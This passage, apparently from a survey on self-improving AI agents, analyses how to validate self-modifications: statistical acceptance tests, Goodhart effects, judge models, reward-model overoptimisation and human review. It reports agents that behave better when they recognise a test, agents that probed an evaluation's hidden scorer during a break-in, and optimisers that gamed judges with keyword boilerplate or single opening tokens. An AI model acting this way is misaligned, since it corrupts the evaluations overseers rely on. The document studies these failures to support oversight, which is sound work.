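| Round 10, two earlier acceptances, eight candidates | 6.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Round 10, two earlier acceptances, one candidate per round | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Round 100, ten earlier acceptances, eight candidates | 11.9 points | 5.3 points |

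With 2,000 tasks, about 400 are contested. An ordinary 5% test would accept a candidate that won 217 of them, while REUSE requires about 260 wins in the tenth round. In that round, even a candidate that won every contested task would need at least 30 of them to pass, so smaller sets are useless. SkillOpt-Lite's validation set on Terminal-Bench has only 18 tasks.

Some of this burden seems unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of rules that accept a candidate when its score clears a threshold, the threshold has to rise at roughly this rate. Otherwise, the proposer that collects lucky features will almost certainly cause a false acceptance eventually. REUSE's exact test falls just outside this class, and the proof uses graded scores instead of pass-or-fail results, so the proof does not rule out a less demanding method for ordinary benchmarks. Operators can also avoid the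 problem by drawing fresh sealed tasks, if they can afford them.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other acceptance rules on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. The proposer, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, suggested up to eight changes per round to a program that trains a classifier. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one sealed set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers ran every rule 30 times with each set size and measured true gains on 50,000 other examples.

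The first five rules in the table accept the candidate with the largest positive gain on the sealed set. They differ in which earlier version the proposer edits or which past results it sees. The PACE-style rule tests each candidate at the 5% level, and the Bonferroni-style rule divides the 5% among all 1,600 possible comparisons. The table gives the average true gain at the end of a run, in percentage points, and the number of false acceptances across all 30 runs.

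| Rule | True gain, 2,000 | False acceptances, 2,000 | True gain, 10,000 | False acceptances, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 7.04 | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.19 | 71 of 426 (16.7%) |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 72 of 370 (19.5%) | 6.56 | 62 of 376 (16.5%) |
| DGM-style | 3.89 | 34 of 193 (17.6%) | 4.03 | 18 of 217 (8.3%) |
| Elite | 6.72 | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.85 | 59 of 410 (14.4%) |
| Niche-elite | 6.46 | 71 of 370 (19.2%) | 6.37 | 44 of 373 (11.8%) |
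| PACE-style | 6.45 | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 7.23 | 3 of 243 (1.2%) |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

REUSE cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero and reached about the same final performance as the best of the other rules. The absence of false acceptances in 60 runs is consistent with the guarantee, but it could also occur by chance if the long-run rate were a few per cent of runs.

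The experiment provides little evidence about adaptation itself. The Bonferroni-style rule did not account for adaptation and let the proposer see the sealed scores, but it also made no false acceptances. Almost all the improvement over the first five rules therefore came from testing candidates properly, which even the PACE-style rule did.

Screening on development data also helped REUSE beat the Bonferroni-style rule with 2,000 examples, apparently because it left fewer drafts to put through the strict test. In the REUSE runs, the loop first screened the proposer's drafts on 20,000 development examples, and only those that passed reached the sealed set. In a further ten runs with these settings, the loop used the sealed set only 4.3 times per run on average. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested a candidate on the sealed set in every round. With 2,000 examples, it accepted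 one change per run, compared with 3.2 for the main version and 1.3 for the Bonferroni-style rule.

A further experiment isolates the effect of the sealed test. With a weaker screen that used 500 development examples, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no true gain and accepted 47 that did. Without the sealed test, the same procedure falsely accepted six candidates in ten runs. Final performance did not differ significantly between the two versions.

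The false acceptances in the main experiment also did little harm. With the smaller set, picking the best of eight led to 75 false acceptances but reached the same final gain as REUSE, because most of the bad changes were small and later changes made up for them. False acceptances may do more harm in an agent that edits its own code, because a bad change can damage its ability to make the next one. The Covertype proposer only adjusted settings such as the learning rate and the choice of features, and it never changed itself.

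REUSE also produces a lower bound on the total improvement since the start of the run, which an operator could report in place of the raw score. One version adds up the bounds for each accepted change. Another compares the final system with the initial system and is tighter because it allows for error only once. With 10,000 examples, the average true gain was 7.19 points, while the first version gave a bound of 2.67 points and the second gave 5.33.

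### Two weaker guarantees

A loop with only a few dozen sealed tasks may have to settle for a weaker guarantee. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that bounds the error for each candidate separately and can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

The test works like a betting game. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the candidate at each contested task. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each loss halves it. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the loop accepts a candidate when the wealth reaches that level, as it would if the candidate won the first eight contested tasks.

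Always betting half the wealth makes the test poor at detecting small gains. The wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. If they differ on 20% of tasks, that means a gain of about 5.2 points. A candidate with a true gain of 2 points has at most a 16% chance of ever passing, no matter how many tasks the loop runs. A smaller bet would allow such candidates to pass, but the test would need more tasks to reach a decision.

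ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems, with a proposer that edited their prompts. The loop reused 40 problems, and ZayxShawn measured the true effect of each change on 120 others. When no large improvement was available, a loop that accepted every higher score made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72–100% were false acceptances, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes. In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. PACE accepted the removal and no other change in all five runs. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well, so the result is better evidence for comparing both versions on the same tasks than for the betting method. PACE's main advantage there was that it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the loop that accepted every higher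 score.

A per-candidate guarantee weakens as the number of tests grows. It also doesn't cover candidates that the proposer adapted to earlier results on the same tasks. ZayxShawn treats that case as an empirical matter.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the error over the whole run. They replace the Gödel machine's proof that a change helps with a statistical certificate, separate proposing changes from confirming them, and divide the permitted risk among all the decisions. The Bonferroni-style rule on Covertype divides the risk in a similar way. According to Sun and colleagues, however, the guarantee requires each candidate to be independent of the data that test it. A loop can meet this condition by confirming every change on fresh tasks, but not if it keeps reusing one set.

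### Gains under other conditions

All of these guarantees apply only to tasks like those in the sealed set, so they don't protect against extremal Goodhart. A larger sealed set would only strengthen the evidence for a gain that depends on, say, the test's time limit.

Three benchmarks from 2026 include held-out tasks from other conditions. They use the results on these tasks only to measure the agents, so the figures show what happens when a loop has no held-out check against these failures.

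In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), agents learned from games over 20 rounds by writing themselves tools, strategies and notes. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the agents never saw results from the held-out games. In chess, Claude Fable 5 raised its score on held-out games from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five checkpoints, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from nearly zero to 36.9%. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. In Go, for example, Fable 5 gained 60 points against opponents of the same strength as in training and 50 against stronger ones. But in Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 37.5 points against training-strength opponents and 50 against stronger ones. Each chess checkpoint had only twelve held-out games, so single scores can be off by more than ten points.

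Agents that improved in one game did not always improve in another. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gain per dollar in the board games, but its average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds of NetHack, a long dungeon game. Claude Opus 5 improved a great deal in Go, but at the last checkpoint it introduced an error into one of its own tools, and its performance dropped sharply. Singh and colleagues required new tools to pass structural and execution checks but not to preserve the agent's score, so nothing blocked that change.

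Trading agents show a clearer loss when test conditions change. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, where agents learn from five market episodes and then face new ones. All five methods that evolve written skills beat an unchanged agent on similar episodes, by between 0.25 and 1.60 points on the benchmark's scale. When the market data was presented differently or the agent traded against different opponents, only two of the five kept a gain, each about two thirds smaller. The other three did worse than the unchanged agent. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. For one method, SkillOpt, disabling the learned skills hardly changed the held-out score, so its apparent gain may not have come from the skills.

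Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, measure how gains fade as the test tasks become less like the training tasks. They ran three self-improvement methods on six games, for 18 combinations in total:

| Test tasks | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| New instances at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| Another game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
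| A game that needs a different ability (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

An unrelated change would raise the score about half the time by chance, so the last two rows show no reliable transfer. The effect also varied widely in size and direction. All three methods improved at a minesweeper-like game after learning from another reasoning game, but learning from the minesweeper-like game made all three slightly worse at the other one. In one game, an agent that had solved every hard task solved only 60% after the changes, although its score on new tasks at the training difficulty had risen from 0.505 to 0.720. Those results rest on only five fixed tasks per game, but a loop that used only tasks at the training difficulty would have accepted the changes.

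A loop could use a second sealed set of tasks from harder or different conditions and reject candidates that do clearly worse on it. The operators would still have to guess which conditions matter, and each additional set needs its own error budget.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may recognise a sealed task as a test even if it has never seen the content. For example, the task may arrive in the same sandbox and format as the training tasks, with no user waiting for the result. The agent can then work differently than it does for users, in which case the sealed score doesn't measure the behaviour users see.

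How much this distorts the score depends on how well the agent can tell tests from real work. Suppose the imaginary coding agent fixes 70% of bugs when it thinks it is in a test and 60% when it thinks the work is real. It recognises 90% of the sealed tasks as tests and mistakes 10% of real requests for tests. Its sealed score is then 69%, but it fixes only 61% of its users' bugs. In general,

overstatement = (h − f) × D

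where h is the share of tests that it recognises, f is the share of real work that it mistakes for a test, and D is the difference in performance between the two. Here, this is (0.9 − 0.1) × 10, or 8 points.

Adding more sealed tasks doesn't change these 8 points. They cancel out when the loop compares two versions that behave the same way, so the loop may still rank candidates correctly. The ranking can go wrong when a candidate gets better at recognising tests or treats tests and real work more differently. Its sealed score then rises while its real performance stays the same, and a paired test counts the difference as an improvement. This is adversarial Goodhart if the agent does it in pursuit of another goal. It could also happen without one, for example if a note in the agent's memory tells it to be especially careful in sandboxes.

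To check whether an agent does better when it is being tested, operators can take real requests, remove private data, and run half of them under test conditions and half under ordinary working conditions. If it does, its scores on sealed tasks overstate its value. Building sealed tasks from real requests should reduce the gap, but a capable agent may still notice small differences between the tests and ordinary work.

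An agent may also try to find out how the hidden scoring works. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to want to understand the evaluation's scorer, not to steal the answers. Those agents were not proposing changes to themselves. But if a proposer did the same in a self-modification loop protected by REUSE, the search would receive information about the sealed tasks other than through the decisions, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

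## Judge models that grade changes

Test suites and held-out tasks work only if a program can check the answers. Much of what operators want from an agent, such as a readable fix or a rigorous proof, is hard to check that way. A loop can instead use a judge model to grade the work, in one of two ways.

A judge of outputs reads what the candidate produced on a task. It can assess qualities that no test covers, and if it also reads the log, it may detect that a correct answer came from a lookup table. A judge of changes reads the proposed edit. It can examine code that none of the test tasks run, such as a handler for a rare error. However, it has to predict the edit's effect from the text, whereas a test measures the effect but doesn't show what caused it.

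The proposer writes much of what either judge reads, including code comments and the explanation attached to a change. A persuasive comment may sway a judge, though it has no effect on a test.

Judge models make mistakes even when nobody is optimising against them. They picked the better of two skills about as often as chance on Terminal-Bench, and model auditors of harness edits missed some of the deliberately planted tampering. Most experiments that optimise against a judge use one that grades outputs, so there is less evidence about judges that grade changes.

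### How optimisation wears out a reward model

A reward model is a judge trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much one can optimise against such a judge before its grades become unreliable. Collecting enough human preferences would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. The proxy's grade was the score M, and the gold model's grade stood in for the true value G.

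They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights so that its answers get higher grades. Both methods first raised the gold score and then lowered it, even as the proxy's grades kept rising. These curves fit the gold score R:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

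R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

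| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from eight. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it on data up to n = 60,000, so the formula also predicted results beyond the data used to choose it.

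Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although this result may depend on the training settings. A model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion.

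#### The four variants in these results

Using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, and they infer that part's size from α. Under their assumptions about noise, regressional Goodhart alone would slow the rise of the gold score but never make it fall. They attribute the fall, and most of the β term, to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond the lengths found there.

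"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" predicts that causal Goodhart will look much like regressional Goodhart in its scaling curves. If informative answers also tend to be long, a proxy may reward length, and optimisation then adds length without adding information. Adversarial effects were not expected, because the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". The paper warns that the curves may break down once models can implement such strategies.

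This assignment is an interpretation, since no experiment separated the variants. For instance, padding could also make answers worse, and a causal failure would then contribute to the fall. The fitted curves are good evidence that overoptimisation happens and grows smoothly, but an operator can't tell from them which repair to make.

### What language-model judges reward

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer judges. It trained models against small judges built on Qwen3-1.7B and graded the results with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Every trained model eventually got very high grades from its own judge. When that judge graded without reasoning first, the larger model's grades fell to a very low level. When the judge reasoned first, the larger model's grades peaked higher and then fell less. The larger model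 is also a language model, so any error it shares with the small judges would not show up in these results.

A few words are sometimes enough to get a high grade from a judge model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run that collapsed because the model had learned to write only an opening such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently rewarded these openings even though it was comparing each answer with a reference solution. Non-word symbols could also trigger false rewards.

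When a judge model gives a high grade to an answer that contains only the opening line of a solution, the failure could be causal or extremal. It could be causal because such openings usually come before real reasoning, and an agent can write one without doing the reasoning. But an answer with nothing after the opening is also very unusual, and the judge may grade it wrongly for that reason, which would make the failure extremal. Operators could test this by adding the opening to ordinary wrong answers. Higher grades for those answers would suggest a causal failure, while an effect limited to bare openings would suggest an extremal one.

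The same problem occurs in self-improving agents. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to get better grades for the explanations the agent gave of its decisions. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The grades rose although the boilerplate added nothing to the explanations, and no rule forbade it. The keywords caused the higher grades, but the optimiser found them by studying the judge, so this is also a mild case of adversarial Goodhart.

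Wahi also found that a judge's results on the examples used to tune it can be misleading. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories. If each directory counts once and the full suite includes the 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Some of the drop may be chance, because 15 directories is a small sample.

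A proposer can also exploit other known biases in judge models. According to the research reviewed in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions, and text written by the same model. A judge can prefer its own answer even when it is worse.

#### Auditing the judge with hidden answers

Operators can measure how badly optimisation has affected a judge if they know the correct answers to some of the questions. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) proposes attaching an answer to each question and hiding it from the judge and the training process, so that only the audit uses it. The main measure is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

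If EM is the share of correct answers, and TPR and FPR are the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, the share it accepts is

p = TPR × EM + FPR × (1 − EM)

Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 69% of answers overall, so the gap between the acceptance rate and the agent's accuracy is 9 points. If optimisation then makes wrong answers more convincing and the judge accepts 70% of them, the acceptance rate rises to 85% and the gap to 25 points, although the agent's accuracy is still 60%.

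The method also gives a risk score before optimisation begins. The score is FPR × (1 − EM), the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and here it is 12%. It ranks settings by how vulnerable they are but does not predict how large the gap will become.

### Several judges with the same blind spot

A loop can average the grades of several judges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites earlier work that found that such groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. One likely reason is that judges built on the same model, or trained on similar data, will often be wrong about the same answers.

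Suppose each judge's error has a part that all the judges share, with variance σ_S², and a part of its own, with variance σ_I². The average grade of k judges then has an error variance of

σ_S² + σ_I² / k

More judges reduce only the second term. In the imaginary coding agent's loop, true gains had a standard deviation of 1 point and errors one of 3 points, and the loop chose the best of eight candidates. If judges with errors of that size do the scoring, the results are:

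| Judges | Errors | Standard deviation of the average's error | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.0 | +0.45 |
| 9 | Independent | 1.0 | +1.01 |
| 9 | Half the variance shared | 2.2 | +0.58 |
| Unlimited | Half the variance shared | 2.1 | +0.61 |

When judges share half their variance, averaging nine of them gives nearly all the benefit that averaging any number could. The shared part matters more when a proposer searches for high grades, because boilerplate that adds four points to every judge's grade also adds four points to the average.

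Requiring all the judges to agree helps less when the judges share errors. If three judges each accept 20% of bad changes and their errors are independent, all three accept only 0.8% of them. But if half of each judge's false acceptances come from a feature that fools all three, all three accept about 10%. Judges from different developers, or judges that look at different evidence, should share fewer errors, but operators would have to measure the overlap on changes whose value they already know.

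Shared error also affects research on judges. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as a reason their results may not transfer to human preferences. If the gold and proxy models make the same mistake, optimisation can exploit that mistake without lowering the gold score.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as a self-improvement loop optimizes agents against it, so the loop could improve the judge too. However, the judge may simply become more lenient. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) tries to prevent this by comparing judges only on items whose correct verdicts are known.

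Each version in the RQGM's archive is a workspace that contains agents that do tasks, judges that grade them, and a meta-agent that edits both. The meta-agent can also edit itself, but not the harness that runs the search. The search proceeds in epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the harness freezes one judge, which grades all the agents' work until the epoch ends.
2. The meta-agent's edits meanwhile produce new judges. The harness tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of items with known verdicts, such as papers with accept-or-reject decisions or proofs graded by people.
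3. At the end of the epoch, a new judge replaces the frozen one only if it does better on the anchor. The frozen judge wins ties.
4. If the judge changes, the harness erases every record that depended on the old one. It keeps the results of ordinary tests, and it re-grades older versions only when the search returns to them.

The third step compares judges using a cautious estimate of their accuracy. For a judge with S correct and F incorrect verdicts, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. A judge with nine correct verdicts out of ten gets about 0.64, so it loses to one with 80 out of 100, which gets about 0.73. This gives some protection against regressional Goodhart, because a short lucky streak isn't enough to get a judge promoted. But the search reuses the same anchor throughout, so it can still favour judges that happen to suit the anchor's items.

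To limit re-grading, each epoch ends when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. Over a run of B evaluations, the harness re-grades at most 2B records in total.

#### Results and their limits

The researchers compared the RQGM with HGM-H, a similar search whose evaluation never changes. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the RQGM's best coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks and HGM-H's solved 75.0%, a difference of two tasks out of only 28. On Polyglot, the RQGM's agent solved 71.7% and HGM-H's solved 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166. In both cases, the loop also used ordinary tests, and the judge, a code reviewer, added a second grade.

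The reviewer's grades probably did not cause the gain on DeepSWE. The loop replaced its reviewer eleven times, and the first ten replacements each accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The best coding agent appeared after only three replacements, while one of these lenient reviewers was in use. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* concludes that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Another possible cause is that most edits changed code shared by the coder and the reviewer, so work on one could help the other.

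A vote can add little when judges share a weakness, as these reviewers also show. Leave aside one lenient reviewer that was given only one failing patch. If the other five had voted on the same patches and kept their individual rejection rates, a majority could have rejected at most about 15% of the failing patches, however their rejections overlapped, while the final reviewer alone rejected 79%.

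The gain in paper writing looks much larger. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the RQGM's best writer and 21.8% of those by the baseline's best writer. When the two searches used similar resources, the RQGM's acceptance rate was still 38.8%. But all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, so they may all favor its writing. No human expert graded the papers. The baseline's fixed reviewer was also very strict, accepting 13% of human-written test papers and 1% of the baseline writer's own, so it probably gave the baseline search little information about which writers were better.

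On olympiad proofs, the RQGM's best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. One of the three graders had evolved alongside that prover, and without that grader's scores the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. It gave full marks to 60% of the RQGM's proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the other pipeline's proofs. The evolved grader had agreed with human grades better than its competitors did, so its higher marks may have been correct, but they would also be expected if the prover had learned that grader's preferences.

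#### Training a judge against its own mistakes

The RQGM can also correct a judge for a known bias. The baseline search's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. In the RQGM's run, after the judge changed, the loop collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. These rejections made up a quarter of a new reviewer's score, and accuracy on human-written papers made up the rest. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. However, its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer.

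Equal acceptance rates don't prove that the bias is gone, since nobody established how many of the AI-written papers deserved acceptance. The method counts each of the old reviewer's acceptances of these papers as a mistake. If some of the accepted papers were good, the new reviewer learned to reject good work.

### Whether the judge should stay fixed

A fixed judge applies the same standard to every version, so grades from different rounds stay comparable. Operators can also study its errors over a long period. A judge that changes may become more lenient. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which model-written code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse.

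The main argument for changing the judge is that an agent can exploit a flaw in a fixed judge for the whole run. In one RQGM experiment with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. Even if the papers had improved, the reviewer could no longer help the loop choose between them. Replacing the judge also removes the reward for tricks that worked only on the old one.

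Gao and colleagues offer a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose operators train a fresh reward model at regular intervals, so that reinforcement learning covers its total distance d in k equal stages. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

Fresh judges therefore reduce the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart, but not the loss captured by α, which includes regressional Goodhart. The formula also assumes that each new judge learns from fresh human preferences. A judge that learns only from its own or its predecessor's grades gains no new information about true value.

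The RQGM's evidence for changing judges is weaker than the argument for doing so. In an experiment on proofs, the full system's prover scored 3.60 out of 7, compared with 3.05 for a version that kept one judge throughout the search, but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* also acknowledges that judges can drift if their anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor confines them to its own standard. Freezing the judge within each epoch is a reasonable compromise, because the loop then compares versions under one standard at a time and operators know when that standard changes.

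#### Grading the same candidates with both judges

When a judge does change, Pu and colleagues propose keeping a set of frozen candidates and assessing them with the old judge, the new judge and a protected reference that the loop cannot influence. Suppose the set contains 200 past changes, and sealed tests show that 80 of them were real improvements:

| Old judge | New judge | Changes | Real improvements |
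|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 70 | 50 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 50 | 10 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 10 | 5 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 70 | 15 |

Both judges grade the same candidates, so the fall in the acceptance rate from 60% to 40% comes entirely from the change of judge. Comparing their decisions with the reference shows whether the stricter standard is better. False acceptances fall from 60 to 25, while false rejections rise from 20 to 25. Without the reference, operators would know that 60 decisions had changed but not which judge was right.

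The RQGM paper reports a similar comparison on 337 coding patches that both the final reviewer and an earlier one had graded, with the benchmark's tests as the reference. The final reviewer accepted 19% of the patches that failed the tests, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewer. It also accepted only 47% of the patches that passed, compared with 89%. Average accuracy on the two groups rose from 52% to 64%, but a loop that relied on the final reviewer alone would reject more than half of all correct patches.

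Comparing the old and new judges on past candidates probably makes the new judge look better than it is. The loop selected those candidates partly because the old judge scored them highly, so they include many that it misjudged, while no proposer has yet searched for the new judge's weaknesses. Operators should repeat the comparison with fresh candidates after the loop has been optimising against the new judge for some time.

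## Human review of changes

A person who reviews a change may know things about the goal that nobody has written down, while a judge model applies whatever standard its training and prompt convey. The imaginary coding agent in the earlier example gained six points by catching every error and returning an empty result. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, would probably reject that change immediately, because users can act on an error message but not on blank output.

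The reviewer usually receives a diff showing the lines added and removed, a summary, and some test results. The proposer writes the diff, usually the summary, and in some loops the tests. But the reviewer can also run the candidate, ask questions, and return the change with comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares comments from human and AI reviewers across 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also tried to understand the change, discussed how to test it, and shared knowledge about the project.

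The only direct evidence about human approval in self-modification loops is anecdotal, such as EURISKO's user deleting bad rules by hand. The studies below cover ordinary software projects, trained models and one security incident. None of them involved people reviewing changes to the agent that would write the next change, so they show how reviewers make mistakes but not how those mistakes build up over many rounds.

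### What people catch that tests miss

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

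Some rejected patches did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had failed to measure correctness. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, faults the tests were not meant to measure. These stylistic faults could matter more in a self-modifying agent, because each version has to read and edit the code the previous one wrote.

The experiment shows that passing the tests was weak evidence that a patch was mergeable, and that people could tell mergeable patches from those that only passed the tests. METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

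METR adjusts for inconsistency using 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. This score accurately estimates the share of good patches only if reviewers never accept a bad one. If they accept 10% of bad patches, the share of good ones is (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or about 41%. The 68% is also uncertain, since with 47 patches the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

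Reviewers can also accept a good change that fails a test. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that failed patches may be valid more often on the problems that models frequently fail.

### Reviewing every change, a sample, or only flagged changes

Operators can have a person approve every change, read a random sample, or read only the changes that an automated check flags. Suppose a loop proposes 1,000 changes, 50 of them bad, and a reviewer catches 70% of the bad changes they read. Suppose also that a judge model flags 86.7% of the bad changes and 9.3% of the harmless ones, the same rates as GPT-5.6 Sol had with planted harness tampering.

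| Arrangement | Changes read | Bad changes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 1,000 | 35 |
| Only flagged changes | 132 | 30 |
| Random sample of the same size | 132 | 5 |

Reading only the flagged changes stops almost as many bad ones as reading every change, with about an eighth of the work. But it only works for faults that the automated check can detect. A human reviewer is most useful for faults that nobody thought to write a check for, and a reviewer who reads only flagged changes never sees those. Reading a random sample of the unflagged changes as well would bring some of them to the reviewer.

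Sampling is better suited to estimating how often bad changes get through. Under the rule in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers can stop reviewing a kind of task once about 3/q audits in a row have found no error, where q is the acceptable error rate. For a rate of 2%, that is 150 audits, since a process with 2% errors would pass 150 in a row only about 5% of the time. But a reviewer who catches only 70% of bad changes needs about 214 clean audits for the same assurance. In a self-modification loop, every accepted change also alters the agent, so a clean record from earlier versions may be weak evidence about later ones.

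A good record can also make reviewers careless. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which reviewers, apparently language models, checked drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the researchers told them the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the researchers told them the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. People may react less strongly, but a reviewer who has approved a hundred good changes in a row has a similar reason to skim the next one.

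### Disagreement and missed faults

A reviewer's verdict contains error, just as a test score does, so selecting approved changes also favors those that had a lenient or distracted reviewer, which is regressional Goodhart. Disagreement between reviewers is one sign of this error. Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, studied 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities. Between 15% and 37% of patch revisions drew both positive and negative scores. When the opposing scores were equally strong, the patch still entered the code 71% of the time on average.

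How much reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. In *OneCodeReviewBench* (2026), engineers answered narrow questions about code. Of 100 cases with two responses, 85 had matching answers, seven had different answers, and eight had an abstention by the second engineer. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five experts judged whether 18 reported mismatches between a program and its documentation were valid. They were unanimous on six, and pairs of experts agreed 61% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.13, implying that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement.

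The experts differed over which behaviour a specification should keep, so part of their disagreement was about the goal. Adding reviewers averages out errors from inattention, but it can't settle what the operators want, so someone has to decide that before the reviews begin.

Maintainers accepted 68% of METR's human-written patches, all of which had already passed review. This resembles how a candidate that scored well by luck tends to score lower when re-scored, although the maintainers also lacked the projects' usual automated checks and may have applied different standards from the original reviewers. If a single reviewer wrongly rejects 32% of good changes, a majority vote of three would still reject 24%, even if their errors were independent.

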